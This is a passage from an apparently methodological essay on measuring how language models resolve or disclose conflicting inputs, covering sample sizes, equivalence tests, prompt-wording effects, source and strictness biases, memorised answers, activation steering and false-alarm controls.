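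These limits apply to more answers of the same kind, but an evaluator who wants to generalise to other questions has far fewer independent observations. If the 24 combinations of question type and surnames are the independent units, the upper limit rises to 12%. If only the four question types are, it rises to 53%. The evaluator then can't rule out that the model would report conflicts for half of all other question types, even though it reported none for these four.

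Dependence also affects comparisons between models. At 1,000 words, GPT-5-mini named both people in 23 answers and GPT-5.2 in none. Since both models answered the same prompts, McNemar's test applies with a split of 23 to 0, which gives p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. But each text has five questions, so the 23 answers could come from as few as five texts, and a split of 5 to 0 isn't significant. Even if the difference is real, it would be less than one percentage point, which hardly matters to a user.

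Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. In his example, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference needs 969 independent questions. He suggests at least 1,000 for new evaluations.

Asking the same question several times helps when a model's answers vary. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier answers. If a model gives the English name with a probability of 55% in every text, at temperature 0 it will typically give that name every time, and a slight preference will look absolute. Östling and Kurfalı used temperature 0 where they could, so their counts show how consistently one language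 was more likely than the other, but not how much more likely.

### A non-significant result is not an even split

GPT-5.2 split 27 to 26 between Turkish and Chinese, the most even split possible with 53 decisive pairs. The 95% interval for Turkish's share still runs from about 37% to 65%, so a real preference of 60 to 40 in either direction would be compatible with this result.

GPT-5-nano favored English over Russian in 19 of 28 decisive pairs, with a p-value of 0.09. A table of significant results would leave this comparison out, and readers might wrongly take that as evidence of no preference, when the result is weak evidence for one.

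The table below shows roughly how many independent decisive pairs an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

| True split | One test | Corrected for ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 200 | 340 |
| 70 to 30 | 50 | 85 |
| 80 to 20 | 20 | 35 |

With at most 120 outcomes per language pair, the multilingual experiment couldn't reliably detect a 60 to 40 preference in any single model. Evaluators also have to allow for pairs that won't be decisive: if a model changes its answer in a quarter of swapped pairs, they need about 800 swapped pairs, or 1,600 answers, to get 200 decisive pairs.

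To show that a preference is negligible, an evaluator can use an equivalence test. The evaluator decides in advance which splits are close enough to even to ignore, such as those between 40% and 60%, and then checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely within those bounds. For a 27 to 26 split, the interval runs from about 39% to 63%, so the test fails. An exactly even split would still need about 75 decisive pairs to pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests with bounds set beforehand. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any significant difference must be a false alarm.

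### Preferences that cancel out

More data won't reveal a preference if the evaluator pools cases that lean in opposite directions. For example, Command R7B's split of 29 to 31 between English and Russian has a p-value of 0.90, even though the model strongly favours the language of the question.

Among answers with a dominant role, Lee and colleagues found a near-even split between roles, 52% to 48%. This pooled split also hid a strong preference in the buyer-and-seller answers, where the buyer dominated 48% and the seller 14%. Excluding answers without a dominant role, the buyer-and-seller split is 77% to 23%.

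A significance test on the pooled answers would mislead in another way. About 6,500 answers had a dominant role, and with that many, a naive test of 52% against 48% gives p = 0.001. The evaluator would report a real but trivial preference for "role A", a label that refers to the buyer in one prompt and the introvert in another.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with drug-label rules. Each of their 166 conflicts set a genuine threshold, such as a minimum age for a medicine, against an altered one. The nine models chose the genuine threshold 51% to 57% of the time, which suggests they could barely tell it from the altered one. But the models that clearly favoured caution chose it 70% to 91% of the time when it was stricter, and 17% to 43% when it was more permissive. Strictness largely determined the choice, but this wasn't visible in the overall average because the genuine rule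 was stricter in about half of the conflicts.

The same thing happened with 31 real disagreements between the US and EU drug regulators, the FDA and the EMA. Overall, the models chose the FDA's rule between 46% and 68% of the time. Every model chose it more often when it was stricter, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

If preferences might cancel across groups, an evaluator can calculate (A − B)² / (A + B) for each group and add the results. Suppose a model follows the English input 40 times and the Russian input 10 times when the questions are in English, and the reverse when they are in Russian. The pooled split is 50 to 50, which gives a p-value of 1. Calculated separately, each group contributes 18, and the sum of 36 gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. The groups should come from the study design, because trying enough ways of dividing the data will eventually produce one that looks significant.

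### When coverage changes the remaining answers

A directional test uses only one-sided answers. If a new prompt raises coverage, the model gives fewer one-sided answers, and those that remain may differ systematically from those that disappeared.

In this invented example, an evaluator asks 200 questions. In 100 of them, the model finds the English document clearly more convincing, and in the other 100 the choice is close. One prompt requires a single answer. Another lets the model report both sides, which it does in 80 of the close cases.

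| Questions | Single answer: English / other | Open prompt: English / other / both |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (100) | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 / 0 |
| Close (100) | 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 / 80 |
| Total (200) | 140 / 60 | 100 / 20 / 80 |

English's share of the one-sided answers rises from 70% to 83% because the open prompt mostly removed close cases from the count. The model's lean in each group is unchanged, so the rise doesn't show that the open prompt made it more biased towards English. Users are better off with the open prompt, since the model leaves out the other document's answer in 100 cases instead of 140.

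Coverage can change substantially when the prompt changes. When Östling and Kurfalı removed the instruction to answer with only a full name, GPT-5.2 named both people in 1,113 of 3,000 answers at 1,000 words, up from 2 of 3,000. Any preference measured in the other 1,887 answers would describe a different selection of cases from the original.

The drug-regulator test has the same complication. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro reported both positions without choosing in 4% of answers when the prompt hid the regulators' names and 32% when it gave them. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 0% and 1%. Naming the regulators therefore changed which of Doubao's answers could be used to measure a preference, but had almost no such effect for GPT-5.4-nano.

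One remedy is to compare only the questions that received a one-sided answer under both prompts. The invented example has 120 of these. If the 20 close cases among them also split evenly under the single-answer prompt, English wins 83% of the 120 under both prompts, and the apparent increase disappears.

The evaluator can also calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. Under the open prompt, the model chose English in 100 of the 200 questions and reported both sides in 80. If it had been forced to choose in those 80, English's share of all answers would have been between 50% and 90%. That range includes the 70% from the single-answer prompt, so the open prompt's results don't show a change in preference.

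## How content and wording distort both measures

GPT-5.2's coverage rose from almost zero to 37% when Östling and Kurfalı removed one sentence from the prompt and kept the texts the same. Wording and content can distort directional tests just as badly, because a model may follow an input for a reason the evaluator didn't intend to test.

### Answer format

Östling and Kurfalı included the instruction "Answer with only the full name" to imitate a user who wants just a name. But a model can't report a conflict, whether by giving two names or adding a warning, without disobeying that instruction. They therefore repeated part of the experiment without it. Each count below is out of 3,000 answers, 2,400 about texts in two languages and 600 about texts in one.

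| Model and text length | Both names, name-only prompt | Both names, open prompt | Neither name, open prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 (0.07%) | 1,113 (37.1%) | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano, 1,000 words | 1 (0.03%) | 367 (12.2%) | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano, 25,000 words | 0 | 12 (0.4%) | 16 |

The name-only counts show how often a model breaks a format instruction in order to give both names, which matters to a developer whose program copies the reply into a database. The open-prompt counts show how often a model volunteers both names when the prompt doesn't restrict the format, which is closer to ordinary chat. Neither count shows how often the model notices the conflict. GPT-5.2 found both names in at least 1,113 cases with the open prompt, so its count of 2 in 3,000 with the name-only prompt is very weak evidence of what it can find.

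Even with the open prompt, GPT-5.2 gave only one name in 1,887 answers (63%). Östling and Kurfalı write that "a large majority" of the conflicts still go undetected, which fits GPT-5-nano's 88% better than GPT-5.2's 63%. The remaining 37% for GPT-5.2 measures coverage rather than acknowledgment.

GPT-5-nano's open-prompt coverage fell from 12.2% to 0.4% as the texts grew from 1,000 to 25,000 words, and missed sentences explain little of the drop. Only 16 of its long-text answers named neither person. Assuming it finds each sentence independently, it found both in about 2,580 answers. At its short-text rate, it would have named both people in about 315 of those answers, but it did so in only 12. Coverage measured on short texts therefore doesn't apply to long ones. Östling and Kurfalı published no open-prompt result for GPT-5.2 on longer texts.

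An evaluator who needs a fixed format can add an option that lets the model avoid picking a side, such as the "uncertain" option that Wang and colleagues offered in one run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in about 6% of trials and GPT-5-nano in about 17%.

An answer of "uncertain" doesn't tell the user that two rules conflict, and a model might give it because the calculation is hard. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation for GPT-5-nano, which answered "uncertain" in 15% to 64% of trials when both rules were written out but in less than 2% when one side was a list of examples, even though working out a rule from examples is harder. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pattern is less clear. It answered "uncertain" in about 10% of trials when formal notation was paired with either the mixed format or examples, but in under 2% when it was paired with plain language.

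Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* with questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. In an early trial with no neutral option, GPT-4o often took a side. They then offered a neutral option throughout the main study. Five models were fairly neutral when answering the questions directly, but took sides much more often when judging two opposing answers or a debate.

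A judge model may favor one side when it grades answers, even if the answers it writes are balanced. Evaluators can reduce this risk by asking the judge whether an answer includes both sides, which is a narrower question than which answer is better. A tie between two answers can also mislead. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the full answers with single words such as "yes" and "no", the judge gave both very low scores, which looked neutral only because there was nothing to assess.

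Östling and Kurfalı's comparison suggests controlling for format effects by running the same texts with a restrictive prompt and an open one, then publishing both counts with the exact prompts. If the counts differ widely, as they do for GPT-5.2, neither should be reported alone as the model's coverage.

### How the prompt joins two instructions

Lee and colleagues tested how much the wording matters when instructions conflict. They combined the same two personas in three ways:

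- "Conjunction" tells the model that it is both a buyer and a seller, then describes each.
- "Dual persona" tells the model that it holds two personas at once and introduces each description with "As a buyer" or "As a seller".
- "Fused trait" leaves out these labels and gives both descriptions as facts about one person.

Answers kept the two personas separate more often with the dual-persona wording, and one persona dominated more often with the fused wording. Testing only the dual-persona wording would therefore make models seem to show users both sides more often than testing only the fused wording would.

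Lee and colleagues measured the size of the change with total variation distance. Let P(i) be the share of responses with label i under one wording, and Q(i) the share under another. Then

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × sum over all labels of |P(i) − Q(i)|

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two wordings have no labels in common. Here is an invented example.

| Resolution | Wording 1 (%) | Wording 2 (%) | Difference |
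|---|---|---|---|
| One persona dominates | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Compromise | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Separation | 18 | 43 | 25 |
| Refusal | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The differences add up to 50 points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.25. This means a quarter of the responses in one column would need a different label for it to match the other.

The average distance across the three real wordings was 0.283. This number means little by itself, because almost any change to a prompt shifts the labels somewhat. With label shares like those in this study, chance alone would typically put a distance of about 0.1 between two batches of 100 answers to the same prompt.

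Lee and colleagues therefore built a paraphrase baseline. They wrote three more versions of the conjunction prompt's opening, such as "You are at once a buyer and a seller" and "You are a buyer as well as a seller", and kept the descriptions and their order the same. The average distance among these four versions was 0.032, about a ninth of the distance among the three main wordings.

The result holds for each model. The distance among the main wordings ranged from 0.244 to 0.339 across the five models, while the paraphrase baseline never exceeded 0.075. The distance varied more across pairs of personas, from 0.123 for the two ethical theories to 0.609 for the introvert and extravert, but it was above the baseline for every pair.

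However, the baseline covers only very light paraphrasing. The four versions differ by a few connecting words, whereas the three main wordings also differ in whether they label the personas and in the final instruction. The comparison shows that restructuring a prompt matters more than replacing "both" with "as well as". A freer paraphrase might have shifted the labels much more, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary rewording is harmless. A stricter baseline would have several people write the same instruction independently.

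The measure also depends on the judge, and judges agreed less about the type of resolution than about anything else they labelled. The average Cohen's kappa between five judge models was 0.62 for resolution, compared with 0.84 for stance. On a shared sample of 120 responses, one judge labelled 47% as separation, while the other four labelled between 18% and 24% that way. Lee and colleagues used a single judge for both distances, so a consistent bias in that judge wouldn't explain the gap between the distances, but the size of the gap could differ with another judge.

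Lee and colleagues also report that the average stance moved much less than the labels. The averages for the three wordings, calculated from their published figures, lie within about 0.05 of each other on a scale from −2 to +2. But these averages pool all eight pairs, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. An evaluator would have to compare the stance across wordings within each pair to show that wording doesn't affect the directional preference.

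### When the stricter rule wins

Content can create a preference that can be mistaken for something else, as in Wang and colleagues' 166 conflicts between genuine and altered limits from US drug labels. A language model proposed each genuine limit with a word-for-word quotation, and a program accepted it only if the quotation contained the measure, the number and a clear statement of what applies below that number. About 17% of the candidate labels passed.

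In one case, the genuine label allows a slow-release form of the drug acetazolamide from the age of 12, while the altered rule sets the minimum at 17. The question is whether the drug is indicated for a 14-year-old, so the answer is "yes" under the genuine rule and "no" under the altered one.

All nine models preferred the stricter rule, which they followed in 52% to 87% of answers. This preference can make a model look well informed or badly misinformed, depending on how the evaluator altered the limits. Let g be the share of conflicts in which the genuine rule is the stricter one, a the rate at which the model follows the genuine rule in those conflicts, and b the rate in the others. Then

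share of answers that follow the genuine rule = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Suppose a model has a = 80% and b = 30%, and only the share of conflicts in which the genuine rule is stricter changes. If that share is half, the model follows the genuine rule 55% of the time. If it is nine in ten, the figure rises to 75%, and the evaluator might conclude that the model recognises real medical guidance. If it is one in ten, the figure falls to 35%, which looks like a preference for false rules.

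Wang and colleagues avoided this by altering the limits in both directions about equally often. They also report that the strength of the preference differed by 15 to 35 percentage points between kidney-related dosing limits and age limits. They can't say why, because the two kinds of rule also differ in wording and in how far the altered number is from the real one.

Wang and colleagues phrased all the questions positively, as in the acetazolamide case, so the stricter rule apparently always led to the answer "no". A model that generally tends to answer "no" would therefore produce the same result as a cautious one. An evaluator could separate the two by reversing half of the questions, for example by asking whether the label rules out the medicine for this patient. A cautious model would answer "yes" to that question.

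### When the regulators disagree

Attaching a regulator's name to an altered rule would have meant inventing a regulation, so the researchers tested named sources with the 31 real disagreements between the FDA and the EMA. They had checked each candidate case against the original documents and dropped two that failed.

Wang and colleagues couldn't use swapped pairs, because presenting the FDA's rule as the EMA's would be false. They instead balanced the cases so that the FDA is more permissive in 17 and the EMA in 14. They gave each model every case with and without the regulators' names, in both orders, three times each, for a total of 372 trials per model.

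This design largely averaged out the models' preference for the stricter rule between the two regulators, but the groups were slightly unequal, which still matters when differences are small. A model that always followed the stricter rule would choose the FDA in 14 of the 31 cases (45%), and an evaluator who saw only that percentage might report a mild preference for the EMA.

Naming the regulators also changed how often some models hedged, meaning that they reported both positions without choosing.

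| Model | Hedged, names hidden (%) | Hedged, names shown (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 4 | 32 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4 | 24 | 20 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 11 | 30 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 25 | 6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The smaller changes are weak evidence. Each case contributes six answers to each column, or about 3 percentage points, so two cases could account for the rises of 5 and 6 points for GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rises for the other DeepSeek model and the two Doubao models, about 20 points or more, are too large to come from two cases.

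Showing the names turns some contradictions into differences between jurisdictions, so the larger rises can't be read simply as greater honesty about conflicts. Two rules that can't both apply when the names are hidden can both be true when the names are shown, because the FDA's rule applies in the United States and the EMA's in the European Union. Reporting both is then plainly the best answer unless the question says where the patient lives. An evaluator who changes the source labels should check that the two sides still conflict.

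A prompt can also reveal a source after its name has been removed. Before reporting any results, Wang and colleagues found that seven rules and two questions still identified the regulator through phrases such as "FDA-approved test", and that three questions contained the answers. They removed these clues, discarded the first run and repeated it. In any study with anonymous sources, researchers could easily check for this problem by searching the finished prompts for such words.

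### What the model already knows

A model may also choose one of two conflicting answers because it memorized that answer during training. Assefa and Cho tested this in *Hidden Commitment* with pairs of contradictory documents. In one pair, the documents give different years for Ireland's independence, 1922 and 1985.

In their closed-book check, Qwen 0.8B gave neither document's answer in 1,131 of 1,386 usable cases (82%). It gave the original answer in 175 cases and the conflicting one in 34, and the other 46 were unclear. The model was therefore about five times as likely to recall the original answer as the conflicting one. If the cases it answered from memory stay in the test set, they could make the model appear to prefer whichever document the evaluator left unaltered.

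Removing cases where the model remembers the answer helps, but a model can still favor an answer it can't recall. For example, a model that can't produce 1922 unaided as the date of Irish independence may still assign 1985 a low probability. A stricter check would show the model both dates without any documents and make it choose. Using invented facts reduces the problem further, although models can also favor one invented name over another.

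Assefa and Cho also looked for the choice inside the model. They recorded its internal activity at layer 13 (of 24) as it wrote the answer. They averaged the activity over answers that came from document 1 and over answers that came from document 2, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

v = (average for document 2 − average for document 1) / length of that difference

The further a new answer's activity lies along v, the more likely the answer is to come from document 2. On questions not used to calculate v, the method ranked a document 2 answer above a document 1 answer 99.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

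Swapping the order of the documents tested whether the direction v tracked truth or position instead of the model's choice of document. With the documents reversed, v still tracked the document the model answered from, with 99.7% accuracy. The model answered from the second document 50% of the time in the original order and 52% in the reverse order, but ruling out a position bias would require comparing its answers to each question in both orders.

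Assefa and Cho used other controls to test whether the signal was specific to conflicts. They gave the model one document alone, the same document twice, and a document with its paraphrase. A small group of neurons linked to the choice was more active with contradictory documents than in any of these conditions. The gap widened on 55 questions where the model's closed-book answer matched neither document, so memory probably didn't cause it.

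To test whether the direction affected the answer, the researchers changed the model's activity directly:

new activity = old activity + δ × typical size of the activity × v

A positive δ pushes the model towards document 2 and a negative one towards document 1. On 100 questions, each tested in both orders, 51.5% of the answers came from document 2 without steering. The share rose to 74.7% with δ = 3 and fell to 32.2% with δ = −3. Steering in a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. In a second small model, Gemma 3 1B, steering changed the source in only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction.

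Disclosure was harder to control. The researchers took 109 questions that Qwen hadn't known the answer to in the closed-book check and had answered one-sidedly despite an instruction to report disagreements. Steering along a separate direction, in layer 17, made it acknowledge the conflict in up to 29. A second direction that discouraged the model from settling on one side raised this to 46, and in 27 of those it left the question open.

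The closed-book filter made almost no difference to the disclosure result. The same method worked on 58 of 141 questions (41%) before the researchers applied the filter and on 46 of 109 (42%) afterwards. Prior knowledge therefore seems more likely to distort a directional test, where it can determine which side the answer favors, than this measure of acknowledgment.

In the experiments on choosing a document, the default prompt told the model to "explicitly resolve the conflict in your answer" if the context conflicted with known facts. That wording invites the model to use its memory and settle on one side. In an audit of 1,443 baseline answers, 33.9% mentioned the rejected answer, but only 10.9% acknowledged a conflict. Counting mentions as acknowledgment would have made the reported rate about three times as high.

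### Relevance and style

In everyday use, the two sides of a conflict also differ in how they are written. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) made an early attempt to identify which features of a text sway a model. They built ConflictingQA, which pairs contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that answer yes or no. They examined which features of the pages correlated with the models' answers and how editing the pages changed those answers.

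A page's relevance to the question strongly influenced the models, which largely ignored stylistic features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. A model could therefore favor a page that addresses the question directly over a better-supported page that deals with it in passing.

Later work has narrowed the implications of this finding. A model that ignores references within a text can still respond to the name of its source. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals as sources, though repeated text could reverse that preference. Wan and colleagues also used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of such effects may have changed since.

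Radharapu and colleagues later used 100 of the questions to study neutrality, and Liu and colleagues used the questions to test claim-by-claim scoring. Neither study updates the original ranking of features, because neither separates relevance from style.

Real web pages differ in many ways at once, so later researchers more often write both texts themselves and swap one attribute between them. Even then, one text may be more relevant to the question than the other. For example, a travel guide might have the heading "When did the bridge open?" while a newspaper mentions the date halfway through a report on traffic. If the model follows the guide, the cause could be the type of source or how directly it gives the date. Researchers can separate these two causes by writing a direct and an indirect version of each text and using both.

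Östling and Kurfalı's test partly does this. One of their sentences about the band calls the singer "John Delcroft, the original lead vocalist", while the other gives the role before the name. They used every pair of surnames in both arrangements, so each name appears in each sentence. An evaluator can therefore check whether the model favors a particular name or a particular sentence wording. However, the surnames all sound English, and Östling and Kurfalı acknowledge that the choice of names and topics could affect how a model treats each language.

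### Models that hedge on everything

A model that ends every answer with "sources may disagree about this" would acknowledge every conflict in a test that contains only conflicts. Adding control cases without conflicts would reveal the problem, because the model will give the same warning when the inputs agree.

Let H be the share of conflicts that a model reports, F the share of conflict-free prompts in which it reports one anyway, and c the share of all prompts that contain a conflict. The share of its warnings that are real is

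c × H / (c × H + (1 − c) × F)

The next table compares how two hypothetical models would do if a quarter of prompts contained a conflict, the upper figure Liu, Ning and colleagues gave for Google searches.

| | Warns about conflicts (H) | Warns when inputs agree (F) | H − F | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 29% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 2% | 38 points | 87% |

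A test without controls would rank Model 1 higher, although its users would soon learn to ignore its warnings. If half of the test prompts contained a conflict, 55% of Model 1's warnings would be correct, so a balanced benchmark makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in use.

The control should use the same prompt as the test and match it in length and number of documents. A single document matches neither. Two copies of one document match both, but the model might comment on the duplication. Pairing a document with a paraphrase of itself is more like a real search result. Correcting one fact in a contradictory pair is better still, because almost everything else stays the same.

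Several of the results above lack such a control. Assefa and Cho used agreeing documents to check the internal signal, but they don't report how often the model said those documents conflicted. Without that rate, it is hard to tell whether steering helped the model disclose real conflicts or made it more likely to claim a conflict whether or not there was one. Wang and colleagues offered the "uncertain" option only on conflicting rules, so they can't say how often the models would have used it on a single clear rule.

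This objection applies less to GPT-5.2's 37%, because an answer counts only if it contains both surnames, and a vague remark about disagreement wouldn't. But string matching can't detect false alarms in a control where both planted sentences give the same surname, because no answer can contain two different planted names. To find false alarms there, someone has to read the answers, or a judge model has to look for claims that the articles disagree.

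The number of controls limits how low a false-alarm rate an evaluator can claim. If a model gives no false alarms on 50 independent controls, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. With 300 controls, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

Controls in which both inputs say the same thing are also fairly easy. A harder set would pair different answers that are both correct, such as the names of a newspaper's editor in 2015 and in 2025. A model that reports a conflict whenever it sees two names would fail on these, while one that uses the dates would explain that the editor had changed.
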